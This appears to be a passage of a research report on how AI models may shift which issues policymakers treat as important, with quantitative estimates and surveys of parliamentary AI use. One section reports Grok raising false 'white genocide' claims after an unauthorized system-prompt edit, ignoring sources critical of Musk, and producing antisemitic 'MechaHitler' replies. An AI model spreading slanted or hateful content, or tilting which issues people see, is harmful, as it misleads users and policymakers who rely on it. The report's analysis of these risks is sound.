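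The judge's errors could still have a political slant despite the high agreement, because the researchers report agreement by type of decision, not by political side. But the slant would have to be large to explain the results. A judge that missed one in ten right-wing arguments and no left-wing ones would add only about 0.05 to the tilt, less than half the smallest gap in the table. The elaboration figures are less reliable, because the annotators reviewed the judge's word-by-word labels instead of producing their own, and reviewers can easily overlook mistakes.

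### How training changes the topics

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares eight families of open models before and after post-training to see which topics became more or less common.

The researchers asked AI models for one-sentence answers about climate change, such as the "best concrete approach" to resolving the climate crisis. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 64 versions of the question. An AI model extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted the terms into 48 topics, partly by hand.

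Post-training made mentions of renewable energy and energy efficiency much more common in models' output, and mentions of alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches, such as collective action, much rarer. In one example, a base model called for "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level", while the post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

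Peter and colleagues measured these changes in log-odds. The odds of a topic are the probability that an answer mentions it divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 10 of every 100 answers mention renewable energy, the odds are 10/90, or 0.11. A change of β in log-odds multiplies the odds by e^β:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^β × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that mention the topic before the change, and p′ is the share afterwards. For renewable energy, β was 3.8 when the researchers compared large post-trained models with smaller base models. Since e^3.8 is about 45, odds of 0.11 would become about 5, which means that 83 of every 100 answers would mention renewable energy. The effect on the share of answers depends on the starting point:

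| Answers mentioning the topic before | After a rise of 3.8 in log-odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 24 times |
| 10% | 83% | 8 times |
| 50% | 98% | 2 times |

The paper states that renewable energy became "almost 50 times more likely to appear", but that figure is the increase in the odds, and the probability rose by less. A topic that already appears in 10 percent of answers, for example, can become at most ten times as common. Part of the increase may also be due to model size, since the post-trained models in this comparison were larger.

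The researchers found a similar narrowing when they asked how to solve poverty and homelessness. Universal basic income rose by 3.3 in log-odds and landlord reform fell by 3.1. If both had started in 10 percent of answers, basic income would now appear in 75 percent and landlord reform in 0.5 percent. Peter and colleagues argue that, on climate change, post-training favours technical fixes over systemic change. Universal basic income would be a large change to the welfare system, so its rise suggests this pattern doesn't hold for every subject.

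The form of the question probably exaggerated the narrowing. Asking for the single "best" or "most efficient" solution in one sentence makes a model more likely to give the most popular answer, and renewable energy may well be a good answer. Base models also needed a differently worded prompt, because they continue text instead of following instructions. Advisers would not normally use a base model, so the comparison helps explain where a model's emphasis comes from but doesn't measure how far that emphasis departs from advisers' usual reading.

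Models can also differ in whether they raise a topic more or less often. The open models mentioned nuclear energy less often after post-training, but a group of commercial and newer models, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mentioned it much more often. If the adviser wants a one-sentence answer on energy policy, her choice of assistant could determine whether that answer includes nuclear power.

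Brainstorming first slightly widened the range of the models' answers. The researchers had some models list 15 ideas, revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more varied, and then answer the original question. Alternative economic systems still rarely appeared in the final answers. An adviser might do better to read the list itself, though the researchers did not analyse the lists.

### Changes made by the operator

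A company that runs a chatbot can change what the chatbot emphasises much faster by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social media platform X asked it about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours and that Grok raised the subject even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

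When a user asked why, Grok replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed part of it. The company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the change had bypassed its usual review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add further checks and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

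Somebody evidently changed the prompt on purpose, but xAI's statement doesn't establish whether that person wanted Grok to bring up South Africa in conversations about baseball. The instruction may have been too broad. Its direct reach was probably limited. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025 and found that Grok's replies typically reached small audiences, although 38 percent of the exchanges concerned politics.

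People noticed the change to Grok because its replies were obviously irrelevant. If the edit had only moved South Africa up Grok's list when someone asked about the world's worst human rights abuses, it might have lasted much longer. An edit can also make a chatbot omit information. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier case, in February 2025, when xAI blamed another unapproved edit for Grok ignoring sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

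A change to Grok later in 2025 came closer to altering issue importance. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would fix the answer by morning. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own concerns. The question didn't mention either subject, so the change affected which problem Grok put first.

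Changing the overall direction of a model's answers seems harder. *The New York Times* repeatedly gave Grok questions from a survey of political ideology. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That month, xAI removed another instruction after Grok produced antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

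Publishing system prompts makes it easier for outsiders to spot an edit like the one in May, if the published version is the one in use. It does not reveal emphasis that comes from training. For example, the open models often recommended renewable energy even though they had no instruction to favour it.

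## How politicians and officials use AI

What an AI model emphasises can affect policy only if policymakers read its output. Many now do. Most parliaments report using AI, and members and officials use it to search, summarise and write. But nobody has measured how much of their information passes through AI. Existing figures mostly cover writing, which usually comes after someone has decided what deserves attention.

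### What counts as use

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, regularly surveys how parliaments use technology. According to preliminary data in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), 88 percent of parliaments use AI.

The IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025) asks whether a parliament uses AI institutionally, whether members use it ad hoc and whether staff do. If a yes to any of these counts as using AI, a parliament where a few clerks have tried a chatbot is in the same category as one that gives every member an AI assistant. The survey also lists tools, including ones for email triage and committee briefings, but it doesn't ask how many people use each one or how often.

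Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, reports that the full survey, published in November 2026, covered 118 chambers in 89 countries. The figure could be too high, because the questionnaire takes five to ten hours to complete and parliaments with good IT departments may be more likely to return it. It could also be too low, because those departments may not know what members do on their own phones.

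COSAC, a conference of the European affairs committees of EU parliaments, asked a narrower question, about tools that a chamber had itself developed or adopted. The answers in COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* show that 27 of 36 chambers had such tools. Thirty chambers described what the tools were for:

| Purpose | Chambers |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research or finding information | 16 |
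| Translation | 14 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing letters from citizens | 0 |

Some of these answers probably describe plans or informal use. The lower house of the Czech parliament, for example, selected drafting and research although it had said it was only considering using AI.

Even heavy use of AI may have little effect on which issues politicians and officials pay attention to. Albin (2026) reports that about 250 people in the German Bundestag had transcribed 2,344 hours of meetings with an AI tool as of 2025. Transcripts make meetings easier to search, but they record topics the committee has already chosen to discuss.

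### AI text in British and Swedish documents

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for AI writing in British written statements, which ministers issue to Parliament, and in Swedish motions, in which members of parliament propose policies.

To build a detector for each language, the researchers took 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Google's Gemini summarised each text, and then either Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote a new version from the summary. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the British ones.

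The detector gives each common word or two-word phrase a weight, which starts at

(c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ is the number of times it appears in the AI texts and c₀ the number of times it appears in the human ones. A phrase that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights of its words and phrases, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI-generated if the total is zero or more.

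The researchers applied the detectors to whole documents and then to individual paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of documents flagged each year. For Sweden, each year's figure covers the parliamentary session that began that autumn.

| Year | British, whole text | British, at least one paragraph | Swedish, whole text | Swedish, at least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
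| 2022 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 2026, to April | 2.1 | 15.5 | – | – |

In tests on paragraphs of known origin, the detectors wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the British human-written paragraphs and 4.3 percent of the Swedish ones. For the recent documents, the researchers therefore ignored very short paragraphs and those with totals near zero. The 2021 row shows how many false alarms remained, since it is very unlikely that anyone in either parliament was writing with AI then. Checking whole documents wrongly flagged only one in each country, but the paragraph method flagged 2.4 percent of British documents and 1.0 percent of Swedish ones.

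If false alarms have stayed at those rates and the detectors miss no AI text, about 13 percent of British statements in early 2026 contained a paragraph of AI text, and so did about 8.5 percent of Swedish motions in the latest session. But the false alarm rate may have changed. The British paragraph figure had already risen to 3.5 percent in 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until that November. All the British training texts also come from Conservative-led governments, and the Labour ministers who took office in July 2024 may favour different phrases.

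A change of government cannot explain the rise between 2025 and 2026, because Labour was in office throughout. But the rise in whole texts is based on very few documents. At their usual pace, ministers would have issued about 260 statements by the end of April, so 2.1 percent is about six. The detectors may also miss some AI use, particularly when a chatbot only tidied a human draft, because they were trained on texts written entirely by a chatbot.

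Chalmers University of Technology's September 2026 press release, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, put the number of Swedish motions written with AI in the latest session at around 300. Roughly that many, out of about 3,000, had at least one flagged paragraph. If false alarms occurred at the 2021 rate, they would account for about 30 of the flagged motions. The release also describes the analysis as covering all motions, but the researchers excluded more than half of them for being shorter than 2,000 characters.

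The researchers searched the documents for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found none that disclosed AI use.

### Speeches and parliamentary questions

The evidence on British speeches is weaker. A Labour MP told PoliticsHome that many MPs use ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches, and that openings like "I rise to speak in support of" reveal its use. PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of "I rise to speak" in the Commons and Lords in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same period of 2023. AI may explain much of the increase, but hundreds of new MPs also joined the Commons in July 2024, and new members may prefer formal openings or copy one another.

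MPs and peers asked twice as many written questions in 2025 as in 2024, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). But the 2024 election closed Parliament for several weeks, so that year's total was unusually low. The Hansard Society, which studies the British parliament, has suggested ambitious new MPs as another possible cause.

If politicians are using AI to draft written questions, a question has become weaker evidence that the politician who submits it cares about the issue, because a chatbot can write twenty in a minute. The number of questions about groundwater could double without any politician considering groundwater more important.

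### Systems for members and officials

The European Parliament is one of the few institutions with a figure for daily AI use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* that about 2,100 people there, roughly 20 percent of staff, use AI every day. In July 2026, several committee chairs complained that members and assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. They had noticed recognisable drafting styles, occasional references to laws that don't exist and a surge in amendments needing translation.

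The Parliament responded by testing its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, which offers members and staff models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The hub is meant to stop them pasting draft laws into public chatbots. It protects confidential text, but doesn't by itself change which issues appear prominently in the models' answers.

*Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) describes how US Senator Angus King consulted Anthropic's Claude on his phone during a congressional hearing in April 2026. He wanted figures on wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary about cancelled renewable projects. King said he uses Claude "all the time" and finds it very useful for data, but that people need to be careful with its analysis. In this case he already knew what he wanted to ask about, so Claude supplied evidence but did not choose the subject.

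The British government has tools that work at an earlier stage. One, Consult, groups responses to public consultations by theme. Another, Parlex, searches the record of parliamentary debates, which grows by more than 500 pages a day. Parlex uses members' past contributions to suggest how Parliament might react to a new policy, according to the government's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*.

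Parlex could therefore influence what officials believe other politicians care about. News coverage seems to affect politicians partly through such beliefs. If Parlex suggests that many MPs would object to a fertiliser ban, the environment minister's adviser may spend a week preparing for a fight, regardless of her own views on groundwater.

Other parliaments also use tools to organise incoming material. According to COSAC, both French chambers sort and classify amendments with AI, and the Italian Senate has automated some of the monitoring behind its press reviews. A press review determines which stories a senator sees, so the choice of stories could matter more than the wording of any speech.

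Parliaments that rely on commercial models also depend on the companies that run them. One parliament told the IPU's meeting in Rome in May 2026 that its provider had recently switched off the model the parliament used, so staff had to find and test a replacement at short notice. Since models differ in the topics they raise, even an accurate replacement could change which issues staff read about.

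### Restrictions and unsanctioned use

Ireland allows officials to use some AI tools but restricts what they can write with them. Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reports that civil servants may not use AI to generate answers to journalists or members of the Irish parliament (TDs). This keeps a person responsible for the answer, but the TD has already chosen the subject by asking the question. The rule wouldn't prevent an official from using a permitted tool to decide which problems to put before a minister.

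Chile's Chamber of Deputies focuses on disclosure. It requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved (Rey, 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*). Nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source. The minister could learn from such a label that AI helped to write a memo, but not that AI left groundwater out of the list the memo was based on.

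Elsewhere, disclosure is often voluntary. Suvanto and colleagues note that the Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents and that British guidance tells government employees to do so where possible. Neither is binding, which may help explain why the researchers found no disclosures.

Much AI use also falls outside official rules. The IPU calls members' and staff's use of personal or unapproved tools "shadow AI", and participants at its Rome meeting described it as pervasive. Some members buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract that the parliament controls. Participants said the main reason for shadow AI is that approved tools often don't meet people's needs, and they concluded that bans alone rarely work. One parliament instead built approved connections that staff could use with their own tools.

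Parliaments seem to worry more about errors than about emphasis. In COSAC's survey, 26 of 33 chambers named accuracy or reliability as a main challenge. The Italian Senate was one of the few to mention bias. Checking an answer for errors such as invented laws would not reveal that an accurate list of water problems omits groundwater.

### Which uses could change what gets attention

The five uses of AI below are sorted by what the person has decided before using it. The ranking is a judgement based on what each use leaves to AI, since no experiment has compared all five.

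| Use | Example | What AI chooses | Likely effect on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what matters | Listing the most pressing water problems | Which issues appear | Largest |
| Sorting correspondence and other incoming material | Grouping a month of letters by subject | Which issues look common or urgent | Large |
| Summarising evidence | Condensing a report on wells | Which parts of a chosen issue remain | Moderate |
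| Drafting | Writing a motion from three notes | Arguments, examples and sometimes extra subjects | Usually small |
| Polishing | Correcting grammar and shortening sentences | Wording | Very small |

Sorting can hide an issue even when a tool discards nothing. Suppose a minister receives 1,000 letters, of which 300 are about sewage and 60 are about the effects of fertiliser in groundwater. Some of the 60 mention a private well, others the taste of tap water or the safety of baby formula. If the tool groups letters by cause, groundwater appears with 60 letters. If it puts the wells and tap water under "water quality" with the sewage letters, and the baby formula under "health", groundwater doesn't appear.

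Whether someone is using an AI assistant to draft text or to decide what matters depends on the request. An adviser who tells an assistant to draft a question about nitrate in wells has already chosen the subject. If she asks for ten questions that would embarrass the environment minister, she lets the assistant choose, though the finished questions might look much the same. Drafting could also influence her later, since the experiments with writing assistants showed that suggested text can shift the writer's own opinions.

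Knowing that AI polished a motion reveals almost nothing about who chose its subject. A Swedish member of parliament might have campaigned on groundwater for ten years, written a motion about it and had a chatbot improve her prose. If the chatbot rewrote enough of the motion, the detector would flag it, although AI had no part in choosing the issue. A colleague might ask a chatbot which rural problem deserves a motion, accept its suggestion and write every word himself. The detector would probably classify his motion as human-written. A count of AI-written motions therefore includes cases where AI had no influence on the agenda and misses cases where it did.

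The adoption figures don't show how often policymakers ask AI which issues matter or let it sort what reaches them. COSAC's "research" category would cover both a question about wind capacity and a question about the main problems in energy policy. No chamber reported using AI to manage citizens' letters, but the survey question covered the chamber's own tools, not those in members' offices. The Labour MP was talking about drafting letters, not deciding which ones to read.

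Even the European Parliament's count of daily users doesn't separate editing text from asking AI what to prioritize. An assistant who uses AI only to polish twenty emails a day is a daily user, while a minister's adviser who asks it for a list of priorities once a month is not, even though her request could determine what the minister works on for weeks.

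## How large the influence on policymakers could be

Nobody has measured how much AI tools change which issues policymakers consider important, so any estimate has to combine studies that each cover part of the question.

| Evidence | Measured issue importance? | Studied policymakers? | Involved AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited newscasts at Yale | Yes | No | No |
| Television report on home health care | Yes | Yes | No |
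| Newspaper and email labels in three countries | No, interest in reading | Yes | No |
| Invented news reports in Switzerland | Only as a possible cause of action | Yes | No |
| Emails to Danish candidates | No, clicks | Yes | No |
| AI summaries, writing assistants and chatbots | No, mostly opinions | No | Yes |
| Budget task with politically biased models | Partly | No | Yes |
| Audits of what chatbots emphasise | Only in the text | No | Yes |
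| AI writing in British and Swedish documents | No, authorship | Yes | Yes |

Only the home health care study found that policymakers changed how important they considered an issue, and it dates from 1983. The study of parliamentary documents covered both policymakers and AI, but the presence of AI writing in a document reveals little about who chose its subject.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment with officials in which AI improved the quality of answers about documents by 17 percent and completion times by 34 percent. On a data task, it lowered quality by 12 percent. Officials therefore have good reason to use AI when they have a lot to read, but the experiment did not measure which problems they noticed.

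A trial in Sri Lanka comes closer to testing AI's influence on policymakers. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (De Silva, 2026) is a registered plan to give some officials who draft or review policy documents an AI platform that searches and summarises government documents and aid evaluations. The trial was due to begin in the second half of 2026 and has no results yet. Its main outcomes are officials' attitudes to evidence and their use of it, so it won't show whether their priorities changed. The researchers have enlarged the trial from 60 officials to 94, but it can still reliably detect only effects of about 0.58 standard deviations or more. That is twice the effect of a one-sided AI summary on attitudes to health issues.

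### Small pushes and selection

An assistant can make an item more noticeable to the environment minister's adviser by putting it first or describing it in more urgent terms. It can also determine whether she sees the item at all. The expected attention an item receives is

A = q × m

where q is the chance that she sees it and m is the number of minutes she gives it if she does. If q is 0.1 and m is 10, the item gets one minute on average.

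The 0.59-point advantage of a newspaper label over a personal email would raise the number of items politicians open by about a quarter. Raising m by the same proportion would increase the average from one minute to 1.25 minutes. Doubling q would increase it to two minutes, and leaving the item out would reduce it to zero, however interesting the policymaker would have found it.

A simple example with assumed numbers shows how selection affects a whole issue. Each week, 200 letters, reports and articles reach the adviser's office, and 10 of them concern groundwater. An assistant chooses 20 for her to read. If it gives every item the same chance, she can expect one about groundwater, or 5 percent of what she reads.

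Now let the assistant give each groundwater item a weight of w, compared with 1 for everything else. Groundwater's expected share becomes

10w / (10w + 190)

With a weight of 2, the share is 20/210, or 9.5 percent, so she can expect about 1.9 groundwater items instead of one. (This treats each of the 20 places as a separate draw. If no item can appear twice, the figure is about 1.8.)

She also reads things that the assistant did not choose. If 30 percent of her reading passes through it and groundwater makes up 5 percent of the rest, the overall share is

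0.3 × 9.5% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.4%

Doubling the weight therefore increases groundwater's share of her reading by about a quarter.

The adviser would have trouble noticing this. Even a neutral assistant would show her no groundwater items in about 36 percent of weeks. Doubling the weight lowers that share to 14 percent, and halving the weight raises it to 59 percent, so she could infer almost nothing from one week without groundwater. The difference would be clearer over 50 weeks, when a neutral assistant would show her about 50 groundwater items and one with the doubled weight would show her about 95.

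The other 70 percent of her reading also limits how much the assistant can hide. If the assistant never showed her anything about groundwater, the issue's share of all her reading would fall from 5 to 3.5 percent, whereas it would fall to zero if everything she read passed through the assistant.

### Low, middle and high cases

The weight multiplies the odds that an item concerns groundwater, so some of the evidence on AI models gives a rough idea of its size. The eight models tested on contested topics seem to have given the left about 66 percent of their words on economic arguments, compared with 53 percent under equal treatment, which is a weight of about 1.7. Before the 2024 US election, Republican issues made up 62 percent of the mentions on Google, excluding the economy, which is a weight of about 1.6 compared with an even split. Post-training multiplied the odds of renewable energy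 by about 45, but the models in that test had to name a single best solution in one sentence.

The weight should compare an assistant with what policymakers would otherwise read, but none of these figures measures that, so a middle value of 1.5 for unintended emphasis is a guess informed by evidence. A company or rogue employee who deliberately biased the tool could choose almost any weight, but a large one would be easier to notice.

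Nobody has measured the share of reading that passes through AI either, and it probably varies a lot. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Redbox, an assistant the British government has since wound down, had over 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. At the other extreme, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day. He gives them unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and repeats this four or five times. (His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.)

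The last column of the table uses the Yale newscasts to estimate how much reading about an issue raises its rated importance. American network newscasts ran for half an hour including advertisements, so 18 minutes of defence stories over four days took up about 15 percent of the programmes. People who saw those stories ended up rating the importance of defence higher than other viewers did, by about 10.6 percent of the scale's range. If the effect is proportional, each additional percentage point of reading about an issue raises its rating by about 0.7 percent of the range.

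| Case | Weight | Reading through the tool | Groundwater's share of all reading | Rise in importance, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended, low | 1.2 | 10% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Unintended, middle | 1.5 | 30% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Unintended, high | 3 | 60% | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| Deliberate, low | 2 | 10% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Deliberate, middle | 3 | 30% | 7.6% | 1.8% |
| Deliberate, high | 5 | 60% | 14.5% | 6.7% |

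The conversion is the weakest step. It is based on fewer than 30 residents of New Haven, and the first few stories about a problem may well have more effect than later ones. If so, an adviser who already reads about groundwater every week would react less than the table suggests.

A small rise can still change a decision when two issues are close. Suppose the minister has time for three problems and groundwater ranks fourth. It trails the third by between 0 and 1 point on a ten-point scale, with every gap in that range equally likely. The unintended middle case adds 0.05 points, which would move groundwater into third place 5 percent of the time. The deliberate middle case would do so 18 percent of the time, and the deliberate high case 67 percent.

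The estimate assumes that the adviser uses the assistant every week, but not that the effect grows over time. It could grow if each week's reading added to the last. The eight-week experiment found no clear build-up, but its assistant rarely mentioned the subject.

### Staff filter before ministers see anything

Most information reaches a minister only after someone else has selected it. Walgrave and Dejaeghere (2016) interviewed seven Belgian ministers and all seven Flemish party leaders for *Surviving Information Overload*. The politicians described office procedures that shield them from raw information and personal rules of thumb for judging what remains. One minister said, "I really filter an awful lot." The politicians were confident that they usually chose well and could easily recover from a mistake.

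Filtering by the minister does not by itself undo an earlier tilt. If the adviser passes on 20 items of which 9.5 percent concern groundwater, and the minister picks five without favouring any subject, the expected share is still 9.5 percent. If the minister's office uses the same assistant to cut the 20 items to five, the odds double again and the expected share rises to 17.4 percent. The minister could correct the tilt by favouring other subjects, but only if she knew about it, and she could not restore items that her staff never received.

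Public servants already use AI to write first drafts of policy briefs and analyse submissions to consultations, according to ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. The most powerful politicians may be especially exposed to what these officials produce. *Hierarchy position & personality predict politicians' choice of information sources* (Joly and Hofmans, 2023), a study of 269 Belgian politicians, found that top leaders turned significantly more to politically neutral sources, such as the civil service. A leader who never uses a chatbot could therefore still receive a civil service brief whose list of problems came from one.

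However, human staff are not a neutral baseline. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 senior staffers from 91 US congressional offices in August 2016. It asked them to estimate what percentage of their constituents supported each of five policies, and compared their answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

The staffers were often far off, usually in a conservative direction. For example, 91 percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Staffers who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with unions and citizens' groups tended to be less accurate. In an experiment within the survey, staffers were more likely to think a letter represented their constituents' views if it came from a business than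 if it came from ordinary constituents.

Only 9.6 percent of the staffers the researchers contacted took part, though they resembled congressional staff overall on most characteristics. The survey also measured staffers' beliefs about which side constituents take on issues, not which issues matter to constituents. The follow-up interviews with 18 staffers are more relevant to agenda-setting. Offices generally log every letter, email and call in a database that can sort them by issue. At weekly meetings to set priorities with the member of Congress, staff review which issues they have heard about most.

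A tool that sorts letters into issues would therefore directly affect priorities. It could make them worse by dividing the groundwater letters among several categories, or better by counting constituents' letters that staff would otherwise discount. An initial error could also grow. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues describe in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* how congressional offices ask for opinions as well as responding to those they receive. An office that mistakenly thought sewage was its constituents' main concern might invite comments on sewage, and the replies would make the first count look right.

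### Whether officials follow AI advice

The effect of an assistant's list also depends on whether the adviser trusts it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food aid. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled whether that suggestion was right or wrong.

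On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, people without a chatbot answered correctly 38 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this to about 20 percent, while a correct one raised it to 73 percent. Caseworkers said they followed about 70 percent of suggestions, and this rate did not vary detectably with the chatbot's accuracy. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (r = 0.04).

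But the caseworkers sometimes rejected good advice, so even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly.

Other experiments suggest that people accept advice selectively. In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. In experiments on assessing teachers, participants did not follow an algorithm blindly when other evidence contradicted it, and they treated its predictions much like a human expert's. But they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

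Selective trust should protect an adviser from a suggestion that seems obviously wrong, such as a list headed by a trivial problem, but it protects her much less from an omission. The caseworkers could see the right answer among the options even when the chatbot recommended another, and the police officers had a specific recommendation to reject. If a list of five real water problems left out groundwater, it would still match the adviser's own judgement, and nothing on it would prompt her to think of groundwater.

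### When many offices share a model

Independent mistakes by different offices tend to cancel out. Suppose groundwater deserves an importance rating of 6 out of 10, and five offices rate it 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Four of them are wrong, but their average is 6. If all five then use an assistant that lowers their ratings by one point, the average falls to 5, and adding more offices that use the same assistant would not correct the error.

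More generally, if each of n offices makes errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two offices have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If 100 offices are each typically off by one point, their average is typically off by 0.1 points when their errors are independent, 0.46 when the correlation between the errors is 0.2, and 0.88 when it is 0.77.

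In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters gave every event about a 50 percent chance, their errors would have a correlation of nearly 1 even if the small differences between their forecasts were random, because both sets of errors would depend almost entirely on the same outcomes. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from people answering the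 same questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It shows that the apparent similarity between models can almost disappear when researchers change their baseline for what independent answers would look like. The apparent similarity also depends on which models and questions they choose.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had influenced human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. He compared the site's forecasts for 179 questions just before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from February 2023 or soon after. When the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the human one, the human forecast rose by about 0.2 points more than the eventual outcome would explain (95 percent confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). This is only weak evidence that people resist AI's influence, because few forecasters can have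 relied on ChatGPT so soon after its launch. The site's forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so its users had little reason to copy the models.

Offices may still choose the same model for sensible reasons. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises an argument by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation but leave everyone worse off, because they all fail on the same cases. If every ministry picked the assistant with the fewest errors, they might all miss the same problem.

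If offices used different models that left out different things, each omission would affect fewer offices. Tech Policy Press' *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy interpretations* describes a test in which several models analysed the same policy document with the same detailed checklist. ChatGPT and Claude identified the document's cybersecurity safeguards and audit mechanisms, while Grok treated it mainly as an export control document and missed the safety provisions.

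Offices that share a model might also receive different answers because they describe themselves differently. In small tests, AlgorithmWatch asked chatbots, on behalf of either a centre-left or a centre-right German politician, which policy the evidence supported most strongly. In one example, changing the politician reversed the answer. But *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives an example in which Grok 4.6 advised against cancelling student debt whether the user leaned towards cancelling it or keeping it. Sharing a model is therefore most worrying when its answer stays the same whoever asks.

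The shared-model argument matters mainly for the government as a whole. The estimate for one adviser is still a gain of 0.05 points in the unintended middle case. But if 100 offices had previously made independent errors, their average would typically have been off by only about 0.1 points, so even a small shared tilt could matter.

### What would make the effect smaller

The estimate already accounts for rival sources, since only part of the adviser's reading passes through the assistant. Those sources would matter more if she used them to check the assistant's answers. For example, if a hydrologist called about a polluted well that the assistant had left out, the adviser would learn about the well and might also ask the assistant about groundwater directly.

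Expertise should also reduce the effect, as political knowledge seemed to do in the Yale experiments. A specialist would notice that groundwater was missing, but a minister who has just moved from transport to the environment probably would not. Ministers have to decide on many subjects outside their experience.

Party and electoral incentives can override a tool's emphasis. More than 80 percent of staffers in the congressional survey said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important in their advice. Nearly half of Democratic staffers, but only 7 percent of Republicans, gave information from unions that much weight. Two offices that receive the same list of problems may therefore act on different ones. Incentives would probably do less to counter a tool's influence on issues that neither party campaigns on and few voters write about, such as, perhaps, fertiliser in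 groundwater.

Privacy also limits the effect of an AI answer. Public pressure can make politicians act on an issue they consider unimportant, but a private list creates no such pressure.

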